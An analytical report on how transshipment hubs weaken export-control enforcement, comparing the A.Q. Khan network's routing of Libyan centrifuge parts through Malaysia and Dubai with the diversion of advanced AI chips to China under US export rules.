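# Transshipment hubs and uneven export-control enforcement: the Khan nuclear network and the diversion of AI chips to China

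## How export controls apply to goods that pass through a third country

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical data abroad. Many of these items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military buyers. A licensing officer therefore focuses less on the item than on who will receive it, where and for what purpose, and learns most of this from forms that the buyer and seller fill in.

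Transshipment hubs make those papers harder to trust. A hub is a port or trading centre where firms receive goods, relabel or resell them, and send them on to a third country. Most of this business is lawful, but A.Q. Khan's network moved centrifuge parts for secret nuclear programmes through Malaysia and Dubai. More recently, AI servers have reached, or allegedly reached, China through Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

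Goods are in transit when they cross a country without a change in the destination on their papers. In transshipment, the goods stop at a hub, where someone takes delivery and new invoices and shipping papers are often issued. Re-export means sending a controlled item from the country that first received it to another country, and it can be legal. Diversion is delivery to a user or place other than the one the exporter declared or the licence named. The usual guard against diversion is the end-user statement, a buyer's written declaration of who will use the item, where and for what. A catch-all control also requires a licence even for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited end use.

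The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on dual-use exports. *Part 734* of the EAR, which covers jurisdiction, treats an export that will transit other countries as an export to its final destination. A seller who knows that a server addressed to Kuala Lumpur will travel on to Shenzhen has therefore exported to China. The rule is difficult to apply because it depends on what the seller knows.

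### From the maker to the final buyer

Suppose a US company designs an AI chip and a foundry in Taiwan makes it. A server builder puts the chip in a machine, and a distributor sells the machine to a trading company in Malaysia, which ships it to a buyer in China who could not have bought it directly.

At the foundry, Taiwan can apply its own export law, and the United States can require a licence because the foundry uses US tools and software. Either government would need to know how powerful the chip is and who really ordered it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra procedures for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. US rules also presume that an advanced logic chip leaving such a firm is a controlled data-centre chip unless the company shows otherwise.

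A licensing office would normally look at the buyer when the chips are sold to Malaysia, but whether one did so depended on the destination. Before November 2026, US controls generally restricted advanced chips going to China and Macau and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). These controls did not cover a Malaysian-owned buyer who declared a Malaysian data centre as the destination, so no US official had to approve the sale and the seller was left to check the buyer. The seller could not ignore warning signs, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns exporters that recent enforcement actions have treated a buyer's own certifications as too weak to overcome other red flags.

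When the server lands, Malaysian customs can physically reach it, but no US agency can. To stop it, customs officers need a Malaysian law that covers both the item and this kind of movement, and a reason to think the declared destination is false. For years, they had neither for chips that only the United States controlled. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for high-performance US chips. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports that the requirement includes chips that only pass through the country.

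The onward shipment to China is a re-export, and it needs a US licence that the trading company would almost certainly not get. To enforce this requirement, BIS must first find out about the shipment. It can investigate abroad, demand information and carry out end-use checks, inspections to confirm that an item is where the exporter said it would be. But its rules commit its officials to act consistently with the host government's laws as far as possible. A check after delivery also tends to come too late, weeks after the server has left.

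The server can also be diverted without leaving Malaysia. If the Malaysian company sells it to another firm in the country, the EAR treats the change of user as an "in-country transfer", which can need its own licence. Malaysian customs would not detect the sale, because the server has not crossed the border. Once the server reaches the buyer in China, neither US nor Malaysian authorities can easily recover it, and their remaining option is to punish the intermediaries.

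Most of the chain would look the same for a vacuum pump from a European factory as for the server. The large difference is that the factory's own government does not ordinarily claim that its licensing law applies when the pump is re-exported from the hub. That government decides whether to allow the first export and can ask for promises about what happens to the pump afterward.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

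The main effort to align national controls on nuclear goods is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Supplier governments set it up in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear explosion showed that a state could misuse technology bought for peaceful purposes. Participants agree on control lists and guidelines by consensus, and each handles its own licensing, customs work and prosecution.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group maintains two control lists. The Trigger List covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, and is so named because a transfer triggers international safeguards in the receiving country. The Dual-Use List dates from 1992. According to the Group, it was created after a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had run a clandestine weapons programme, largely by buying dual-use items that no guideline covered and using them to build Trigger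 List items. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation identifies the country as Iraq. To keep the Dual-Use List narrow, participants consider whether proliferators have sought an item, and whether controlling it is feasible and useful, before adding it.

A narrow control list omits items just below its technical thresholds, and a buyer can order those instead. The participants responded in 2004 with a catch-all provision, under which each should require authorisation for an unlisted item that is or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. The provision helps only when somebody suspects that intention, and a trading company in a hub gives little ground for suspicion if it has a plausible industrial customer.

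The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no inspectorate, court, formal secretariat or general budget, and it cannot penalise participants. Japan's mission in Vienna circulates its documents, the United States runs its information-sharing system and Germany hosts its website. The group as a whole does not consider licence applications. Implementation may be divided even within one government. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the commission shares this work with the Energy Department and the Commerce Department.

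A participating government that refuses a dual-use sale notifies the others, and they consult it before approving such a transfer. This "no undercut" practice stops a buyer from shopping around after a rejection. It works less well against a buyer that no government has yet rejected, such as a newly formed front company (a firm that buys or ships goods while concealing the real customer).

The guidelines anticipate onward sales. For Trigger List items, the importing government must promise not to re-transfer them without the exporting government's consent. For dual-use goods, an older text of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* calls for a supplier dealing with a country that does not adhere to the guidelines to obtain assurances that the supplier's consent will be sought before any retransfer.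 The provision uses the word "should", and suppliers apply it within their own law and practice. If the promise is broken, the supplier can refuse the next sale.

The UAE, Malaysia and Singapore are not among the 48 governments that participate in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China has participated since 2004. The group's guidelines are not legally binding on participants, who commit to carry them out through national law, and they place no obligation on other states. Any government may adhere to them unilaterally by writing to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the group's chair encourages transit and trans-shipment countries to do so. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, imposes a separate duty, and the group's *Adherence* links national export, transit and trans-shipment controls to it. Before then, hubs could largely decide for themselves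 whether to police nuclear-related goods passing through them.

### How US law follows an item abroad

The United States claims broader jurisdiction. Its controls are extraterritorial, meaning that they still apply to an item after it leaves US territory. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover US-origin items anywhere in the world and anything physically in the United States, even in transit between two other countries. They also cover a foreign-made product if controlled US components exceed 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a small group of embargoed destinations. For some products, any US content is enough.

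Most AI chips come under US control through the foreign direct product rule, because foundries outside the United States make them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover an item made entirely abroad, with no US content, that never enters the United States. The version of the rule for advanced computing works in two stages.

1. The item must be a controlled AI chip, or a computer or component containing one, and it must have the right ancestry. Either it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. It is enough for one "major component" of the plant to qualify, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines that as equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.
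2. Someone must have knowledge that the item is going to a destination, or to a kind of company, that the rule covers.

Practically every leading AI chip is subject to the EAR because US firms supply tools and design software throughout the industry. Whether a particular shipment also needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination, the end use and the end user.

The Entity List names foreign parties to whom no one may send controlled items without a licence. For some of them, a footnote extends US control to additional foreign-made goods whenever the listed party is involved in the deal, even as an intermediate consignee. The list is weak in transshipment hubs because it works by name. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes that a legally distinct, unlisted subsidiary has not historically inherited its parent's listing, and Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension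 Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) adds that some companies formed affiliates specifically to trade without using a listed name. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule covering any foreign firm at least half owned by listed parties. It then suspended the rule for a year and, in November 2026, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, in line with a US-China trade truce.

This gap is smaller for AI chips because the chip rules have their own headquarters test, which covers the Singapore subsidiary of any Chinese company, whether or not the parent is listed. Neither approach helps when the ownership is hidden.

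### The chip rules before November 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current controls, which were aimed at China and covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and supercomputers. BIS (2023) reasoned that such chips train AI models that could improve weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Applications to export the best chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

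A year later BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, from its technical test. The revised test used total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, and performance density, which relates that power to the chip's area. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS had seen Chinese entities using third countries to divert or gain access to restricted items. In response, BIS extended the licence requirement to more destinations, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Vietnam. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) puts the total at 43 countries.

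BIS treated the new destinations more leniently than China. It adopted a presumption of approval for countries outside Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations that includes China, unless the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. So from November 2023, a US official reviewed shipments to local companies in the UAE and would normally approve them. Singapore and Malaysia were not among the new destinations, so equivalent shipments there got no such review. This difference greatly affected how the three hubs later dealt with Washington.

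In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The regulations as printed in April 2026 therefore still gave the advanced computing rule a worldwide scope that nobody was applying.

The last change before November 2026 loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, moved some exports to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a range that takes in Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The conditions are heavy:

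- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US customers.
- China and Macau together may receive at most half as much computing power, in a given model, as US customers have.
- The recipient must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users connected with China and seven other places.
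- An independent laboratory must test a sample of each shipment inside the United States.

The testing condition requires a chip made in Asia to enter the United States on its way to China. The United States also charges a 25 percent tariff on imported chips of the same class, with exemptions for those that stay for US use.

BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States. Sending China an H200 that is already in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. So does a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, even though the parent in Beijing can now apply for the same chip with some hope of success. Morgan Lewis read these limits as a guard against circumvention through intermediary countries, which seems right. Chips above the thresholds still face a presumption of denial by every route, so Chinese buyers who want the newest models have as much reason as before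 to buy through a hub.

### Who is bound in a hub

The United States holds that the EAR binds anyone who re-exports or transfers an item subject to it, whatever their nationality. A Malaysian trader with a rack of Nvidia servers needs US permission to send them to China and must also obey Malaysian law. Under the EAR, complying with one country's law does not excuse breaking the other's. Some rules apply to people rather than goods. US citizens and companies may not support nuclear weapons work anywhere, regardless of where the equipment was made, and a BIS denial order can bar a foreign trader by name.

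If the same trader resells a European machine tool with little or no US content, only Malaysian law and any promise made to the supplier govern the resale, unless a US order or sanction names someone in the deal. The hub's officials have no duty to enforce the EAR, and they cannot arrest anyone or seize goods for a breach of it unless their legislature has created a matching offence or allowed them to act on a foreign request.

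One commenter on the 2022 chip rule told BIS that small firms, and even large foreign multinationals, might not know whether they were complying. BIS disputed that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but it still simplified it.

For most of this period, US re-export controls also did not cover remote users of restricted chips. BIS had long held that using a computer over a network is not, by itself, an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent capacity on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre without a re-export taking place. The rule of November 2026 then required a licence for large-scale remote access.

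## The Khan network in Malaysia and Dubai

Abdul Qadeer Khan headed the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Pakistan did this with gas centrifuges, in which a thin cylinder called a rotor spins uranium gas at very high speed inside a casing. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant needs thousands of them, and each has about 100 different components.

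Pakistan could not buy such parts openly, so Khan got them through middlemen, many of them European. In *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, Lin describes how the channels Khan had built for buying later carried equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network used Dubai both when it bought for Pakistan and when it supplied these countries. Money was one motive, and *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) adds pan-Islamism and Khan's hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology.

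### Why the network used Dubai

Dubai opened a port at Jebel Ali in 1979 and set up a free zone there in 1985. Companies in the zone paid no import or export duties and no corporate or personal taxes, and they were exempt from the usual rules on local ownership and capital. These details come from a chronology in *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2007), which the Wisconsin Project, a US non-profit, sent to BIS when the bureau was considering a list of countries prone to diversion. Foreigners could still set up companies elsewhere in Dubai if they had a local partner. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whom President George W. Bush later called Khan's deputy, founded SMB Computer in Dubai in 1981. He held 49 percent, according to government records cited by the Taipei Times, and a UAE citizen held the 51 percent that the law required.

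Dubai's customs agency advertised that its re-export policy let traders ship goods through "without any hassles". Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz of the Wisconsin Project argued in 2004 that this gave companies "automatic deniability", because a manufacturer could say it had shipped goods to Dubai and didn't know where they went next. They were campaigning for pressure on the UAE, and many entries in their organisation's chronology are qualified with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The evidence for one early case, which did not involve Khan, comes from German and Norwegian government audits. In 1982 Alfred Hempel, a West German exporter, sent 70 tons of heavy water, a material for nuclear reactors, from China to Dubai. Someone then changed the shipping labels, and 60 tons went on to India and 10 to Argentina.

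Pakistan's suppliers allegedly used the same route. In 1983 a Dutch trader reportedly tried to send a high-speed oscilloscope to an electrical firm in the UAE without a licence, and the chronology gives Pakistan as the likely destination. In 1985, according to German customs documents, employees of the German company Leybold-Heraeus made enrichment components that went to Dubai through Switzerland and France. French investigators reportedly believed that Pakistan was the final recipient. These cases involved the laws of the European countries the goods had left, whose customs officers could no longer stop the goods once they reached Dubai.

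The sales to Iran also began in Dubai. Khan's associates reportedly met Iranian officials there in 1987 and offered them centrifuge drawings, as many as 2,000 centrifuges, and equipment for casting the core of a bomb. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) gives the best account of an actual delivery, based on what Tahir told Malaysian police after the network was exposed. Tahir said he had met Khan while selling air conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. In 1994 or 1995, Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran, and Tahir transferred them in Dubai to a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. The Iranians paid about US$3 million in UAE dirhams, delivered in two briefcases.

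Tahir gave his account as a suspect, but other evidence fits it. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by the former weapons inspector David Albright, had found that Iran received components for roughly 500 centrifuges that Pakistan had retired. Pakistan and the UAE had few laws against such a shipment at the time. The earliest Pakistani export rules that Lin lists date from 1998, and a later version exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence. The UAE signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in September 1995.

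### Libya orders 10,000 centrifuges

Libya initially told international inspectors that it had decided in 1995 to seek Khan's help, and Tahir remembered the first approach as coming in 1997. Both dates were too late. Libya supplied a new timeline in 2007 and 2008 after members of the network contradicted its account, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. In the inspectors' revised account, as summarised by the Los Angeles Times (2008), Khan offered centrifuges in 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the people and the money. It came back five years later and made a deal in 1991. The United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya the following year, and the equipment sat in a Dubai warehouse. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. The embargo had delayed the trade for years, which no export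 licensing office is known to have done.

These first machines were P1s, which have aluminium rotors. The more advanced P2 has a steel rotor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the Libyan versions L-1 and L-2. According to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), Libya received two P2 test machines in September 2000 and ordered 10,000 more, and the first components arrived in December 2002. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that about 3,000 centrifuges could make enough material for one bomb in a year, which would mean about three bombs a year from a plant with 10,000. Milhollin and Motz gave a figure of about 10 weapons a year.

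An order for 10,000 centrifuges meant about a million parts. The network divided the work among roughly half a dozen main workshops, choosing each for its materials and machines. According to Dawn's summary of the institute's findings, a workshop typically imported metal or subcomponents, made the part and sent it under a false end-user certificate to Dubai, where it was repackaged for Libya. Some parts crossed several borders before reaching Dubai. For example, a Swiss workshop made aluminium housings for the motors, and another part of the network inserted the motors in Turkey. An export officer looking at any one of these shipments would have seen only a fraction of a centrifuge, bound for a trading centre.

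Malaysia supplied up to about 15 percent of the components, all of them non-rotating aluminium parts, which are easier to make than the steel rotor. The network seems never to have found a workshop to make the P2 rotors, and the IAEA found that Libya had received no rotating parts for its 10,000 machines.

### The contract with SCOPE

Tahir had planned to make the aluminium parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he took the business to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company whose parent, Scomi Group, provided services to the petroleum industry. SCOPE machined parts for cars and other equipment at a factory in Shah Alam with about 30 permanent staff. According to the Royal Malaysia Police, Tahir presented the order as oil and gas components bound for Dubai. The single order was worth about RM13 million (roughly US$3.4 million at the time).

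According to the Taipei Times, Scomi executives said Tahir had claimed to represent Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai trading company. Peter Griffin, a British businessman, had founded the company and still owned part of it. By his own account, he had supplied Khan when Pakistan was first developing its nuclear capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) retells an interview in which he recalled British customs investigators asking how he could help Pakistan get the bomb, and defended himself by saying the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick". But he and his son Paul, who Tahir said had taken over its management, denied any part in the Malaysian shipments. According to OODA Loop's *MI6 seized computers from British suspect*, they said someone had framed them and that they had cleared all their exports with the British.

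The Malaysian police had one document against Peter Griffin from the planning stage, a brief note dated 10 March 2001 that he allegedly signed. It recommended machinery for the factory, including a Cincinnati Hawk 150 machining centre like the one SCOPE later installed. If the note is genuine, Tahir's associates were choosing equipment before the factory existed. SCOPE's predecessor, Prisma Wibawa, had no production facility, and the company set one up only later that year. The police stressed that the centrifuge work was a one-off order and not SCOPE's core business. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says instead that Khan's operation "took over" the factory. The police's own evidence about who chose the machines gives some support to that description, but it does not show that SCOPE's managers knew what the parts were for.

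SCOPE needed no licence for the work. The police pointed out that Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act had no provision for controlling such components. They also argued that SCOPE had broken no international rule, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear material and not equipment. That reading is narrow, since Article III forbids parties to supply equipment especially designed for producing fissile material unless international safeguards apply. But the article binds governments, and Malaysia had not turned it into a licensing requirement for companies.

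The police also noted that Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more access and more information, including about trade in specialised nuclear equipment. They argued that it would not have covered the parts anyway, since these were basic components and not a complete centrifuge. This argument is doubtful, because a control on enrichment equipment would achieve little if an exporter could avoid it by sending the machine in pieces.

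SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it believed they were for the oil and gas industries and did not know their final destination. The police accepted this. Their position was awkward because the prime minister had ordered the investigation and his son was the largest shareholder in Scomi Group, as Dawn reported. Parts of their statement read like a defence of the company and of Malaysia, and at the end they ask the IAEA to investigate Europeans. Still, the police published the shipping records that connected SCOPE to Dubai, and none of the evidence they presented contradicts the company's account.

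### The aluminium

SCOPE bought its metal from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German supplier. The police put the total at 300 metric tons of round bar and tube in two grades, 6061 and 6082. They said neither grade was controlled, so the purchase aroused no suspicion among the staff.

Albright's Institute for Science and International Security obtained hundreds of Bikar's internal papers in 2004. Its *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces a few with commentary. Bikar supplied the aluminium as "preforms", partly machined tubes or rods that needed only final cutting on a computer-controlled tool. One delivery contained tubes 2,300 millimetres long, with an outer diameter of 212 millimetres and an inner diameter of 168. SCOPE cut each into two outer casings for P2 centrifuges. A tube of that size weighs about 80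 kilograms, so the 2,208 casings that authorities later seized in Italy would have used about 90 metric tons, nearly a third of the police figure.

An invoice from June 2002 undermines the claim that SCOPE bought only uncontrolled metal. It lists preforms for the P2 centrifuge, but also tubes of a stronger alloy, 7075, for P1 rotors. Such tubes appear on nuclear-related dual-use control lists and usually need a licence. The invoice was addressed to Urs Tinner, SCOPE's Swiss technical consultant. The police may have been right that SCOPE could not make the vital rotating parts, but another Malaysian company nearby made the rotor tubes for the network.

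It is less clear which country's licence the 7075 tubes needed. The police said Bikar should have told the German government if the metal was on a control list. Germany participates in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its licensing rules would have applied to listed metal leaving the country. But the seller was a company in Singapore, which does not participate, and it bought from several suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia. In one case the aluminium came from a Russian company through a Swiss broker, and such metal would not have had to pass through Germany. The institute does not report whether anyone applied for a licence for the 7075 tubes. The ordinary grades needed no licence unless an official already suspected the end use, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had not yet adopted its catch-all provision.

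The institute remarked on how openly the buyers and suppliers communicated. In October 2001 Bikar's Singapore office faxed its German parent to ask for an urgent delivery, and in early March 2002 it asked the Swiss broker for a discount because about 20 percent of the tubes were of poor quality. SCOPE had sent 15 drawings showing the defects, at Tinner's request. The buyers behaved like an ordinary engineering firm with a complaint, which probably protected them better than secrecy would have.

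### Why the parts could pass as oil and gas components

Tahir sent Tinner to Shah Alam as a manufacturing consultant. The Royal Malaysia Police dated his full-time appointment to April 2002, but the Bikar papers list him as the contact for a Prisma Wibawa purchase in November 2001, so he was involved almost from the beginning. He bought the machines through his father and his brother's Swiss company, imported them and set them up. They included British and French computer-controlled tools. The police did not discuss whether any of the tools had needed a British or French export licence.

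Staff saw Tinner as a careful worker. He took back his drawings whenever they finished a component, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and many of them said he erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. A wary manager might have questioned some of this, but many customers guard their designs, and no Malaysian rule at the time made exporters of unlisted parts responsible for noticing warning signs.

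The parts themselves gave little away. The police listed nine types from the five containers that the authorities seized in Italy:

| Part | Number seized |
|---|---|
| Positioner | 10,549 |
| Flange | 4,525 |
| Casing | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 |
| Top end | 1,680 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 |
| Top spacer | 608 |
| Clamp holder | 400 |
| Total | 25,442 |

If each centrifuge needs one casing, this cargo held enough casings for about 2,200 of the 10,000 machines Libya ordered. It held enough positioners for all 10,000. SCOPE's records showed 14 types of component, although the police elsewhere gave the number as 12.

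Most of these are tubes, rings and fittings made of common grades of aluminium, similar in shape to parts used in oil drilling and water treatment equipment. The cover story also suited everyone in the chain, since a subsidiary of an oil services company was making metal parts for a buyer in the Gulf. Malaysia's prime minister called the components "generic". Police showed photographs to the country's Atomic Energy Licensing Board and its nuclear research institute, whose experts found it hard to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The board replied that they could fit "many industrial or home components", and that no one could identify the machine without seeing much more of the assembly.

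The test was less demanding than it sounds, because the experts had only photographs. An inspector with Tinner's drawings would have had exact dimensions and tolerances, and could have compared the parts with known centrifuge designs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List also covers items based on what they were designed for, not how they look, and these parts followed a centrifuge design. A company in a participating country would have needed a licence to export them even if they looked like plumbing. A customs officer there could still have missed them, but once someone recognised the parts, prosecutors would have had an offence to charge.

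### Four consignments to Dubai

SCOPE shipped the finished parts in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. According to its records, all four went to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. Malaysia required no export licence for the parts. The network's Turkish workshops shipped under false end-user certificates, which are useful only where an exporter has to produce one. The police mention no such certificates for SCOPE.

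The police also found a delivery note dated 1 August 2002 for goods addressed to Gulf Technical Industries. On Tinner's instructions, SCOPE sent them to another Dubai company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The Wisconsin Project treats this delivery as one of the four consignments. That is hard to reconcile with the records, because the note predates the first of the four by four months and all four supposedly went to Aryash. Either the note has the wrong year or there was an earlier, fifth delivery. This matters to the Griffins because the note is the only shipping paper in the police account that names their company, and the goods went elsewhere.

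US and British investigators nevertheless said that Gulf Technical Industries had put the centrifuge parts on the ship for Libya, according to the Taipei Times. The Malaysian police said that Tahir had sent the containers. Both claims could be true if Tahir was using the company's name, with or without its consent. The police recorded no statement from Aryash or Desert Electrical about what they knew.

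SMB Computer's role is also uncertain. Bush called it a "front for the proliferation activities of the A.Q. Khan network". Tahir's younger brother, who described himself as owner and manager of the wider SMB Group, replied that it dealt only in legal computer sales and that Tahir neither owned nor managed any of it. The Malaysian police contradicted him, naming Tahir as managing director and co-owner of the group. Yet their account of the SCOPE shipments does not mention SMB, and Scomi's executives said they had never heard of it. The company gave Tahir a respectable reason to be doing business in Dubai, but the published shipping records cannot establish whether it also bought or moved centrifuge parts.

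UAE law did little to restrain the re-export of the consignments from Dubai to Libya. As late as March 2007, the Wisconsin Project was urging the United States to adopt measures that might prompt the UAE "to move toward implementing export and transit controls". The shipments do not appear to have needed a US re-export licence either, since a Malaysian factory had cut the parts from European and Russian metal on mainly European machines. Any assurance about the final destination would have had to come from Aryash, and no government had asked it for one.

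The network does not seem to have disguised the goods thoroughly. Dawn described repackaging in Dubai as the usual practice, but the parts reached Italy in wooden boxes that still had SCOPE's logo on them. SCOPE's paperwork, however, ended in Dubai, and the Royal Malaysia Police found nothing to show that the company had exported anything to Libya. The police took this as evidence of its innocence. That may be right, but shipping through a hub produces the same lack of evidence when a manufacturer prefers not to ask where its goods are going.

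### The seizure of the BBC China

In September 2003 US and British intelligence services learned that a freighter would leave a Gulf port with centrifuge parts for Libya. The ship was the German-owned BBC China. Dawn reported that the two governments told the German authorities, who contacted the owner shortly after the ship had passed through the Suez Canal. The owner told the captain to change course, and a US Navy ship escorted the freighter to Taranto, Italy, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Officials searched it there on 4 October and removed five containers. US officials quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* said the ship had been less than two days from Libya and its manifest did not list the cargo.

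Diverting the ship depended on its German owner's cooperation and did not require first proving that an exporter had lacked a licence. A State Department spokesman credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led arrangement in which 16 countries, including Germany, had agreed to cooperate against trade in weapons of mass destruction. The initiative may have made it easier to ask Germany, but the information came from the intelligence services, and without it the ship would have continued to Libya.

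US officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, several times what SCOPE was due to receive for all four consignments. Libya may have been paying the network a large markup, or the officials may have been estimating what the parts were worth to a weapons programme. The officials also disagreed about how much the seizure had contributed to Libya's announcement on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. One said it had sped up secret talks that were already under way. Another thought there was a case that the seizure had led to the announcement, but that it was difficult to be sure.

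The search also missed another container of P2 components from the same voyage, which arrived in Libya in March 2004. The IAEA said it had "escaped the attention" of the authorities who seized the ship. Libya itself reported the container. An expert familiar with the investigation told Reuters, in a story carried by Business Recorder, that the components had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai. Albright called the episode an example of the "failure of export controls", according to Dawn. It was equally a failure of the search, since the officials had the right ship and port but left a container on board.

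### What customs officers stopped and what intelligence services stopped

Customs officers stopped some of the network's goods, but in countries whose own laws restricted those goods. In May 1999 British customs reportedly seized up to 20 tons of components, including high-grade aluminium, that had come from the United States and were about to leave for Dubai. Officials believed they were ultimately bound for Pakistan. In 2001 a British court convicted the exporter, Abu Bakar Siddiqui, of illegally exporting strategic materials, including high-strength aluminium bars. British law required a licence to export the metal, and British officers could reach it before it left. Three years later SCOPE bought high-strength aluminium tube in Singapore and brought it into Malaysia, apparently without anyone intervening.

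There is no record of customs in Malaysia or Dubai stopping any of SCOPE's four consignments. RUSI identifies the cargo seized in Italy as the fourth, and the IAEA found that Libya already had a large number of P2 components by December 2003, many still in unopened boxes. A later IAEA report, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), confirmed that the network had arranged the production and delivery of parts for all 10,000 machines. Malaysian officials learned about the case only on 10 November 2003, five weeks after the seizure, when CIA and MI6 representatives visited the police.

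That October, an exporter also sent 66 triggered spark gaps, high-speed switches that can detonate a nuclear weapon, from the United States to South Africa without the required licence. They then travelled through Dubai to Pakistan. The US government knew about the shipment and protested, but UAE customs officials let it continue, according to Milhollin and Motz. US law still covered the switches, but only UAE officials could hold them in Dubai. Those officials might also have let the BBC China's containers through if Washington had asked Dubai to hold them. This may be one reason why the United States dealt with the BBC China through its owner after the ship had left.

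Intelligence services had been investigating the network for some time. In June 2003, British and French officers took computers from Peter Griffin's home in France. Tinner was a CIA informant. Some reports date his work for the agency to 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Tinner has said that he falsified some of the components. The institute doubts he was doing this in March 2002, when he was complaining about bad tubes and his family was earning considerable sums from the Libyan work.

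If the earlier dates are right, US intelligence may have had a source inside the operation before SCOPE shipped anything, and let at least some of the parts go to learn more about the network. If the Swiss prosecutors are right, the first consignment had probably reached Dubai before the CIA had a formal source at the factory. In either case, the intelligence work was meant to uncover and break up the network, which did not necessarily include stopping every shipment. A customs service enforcing a control list and a licensing requirement would not have had that reason to delay stopping the parts.

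The route stayed open after the seizure at Taranto. Tahir, whom Malaysia detained in May 2004, told the police that he had arranged another shipment only two weeks after the seizure. Electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from a Turkish supplier went through Dubai to Libya without being stopped.

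## The prosecution of the Khan network, country by country

In *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz put the number of key people in the Khan network at upwards of 50. Albright and Rietz attended the last big trial, in Switzerland, and their institute had earlier helped the Swiss prosecutors. Between 2005 and 2012, courts in four countries convicted seven of the network's best-known figures, but Khan himself never faced a court. Most of the time the seven spent in custody was before a verdict.

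| Figure | Country | Charge | Result | Time held | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | None | Conditional pardon, 2004 | House arrest, eased in stages until 2009 | Political protection |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | None | Release, 2008 | About 4 years | No applicable offence |
| SMB Computer | UAE | None announced | Closure and frozen accounts, 2004 | – | Little law on re-exports |
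| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Export and weapons offences | 5½ years, 2008 | About 2 years, before the verdict | Missing foreign evidence; plea deal |
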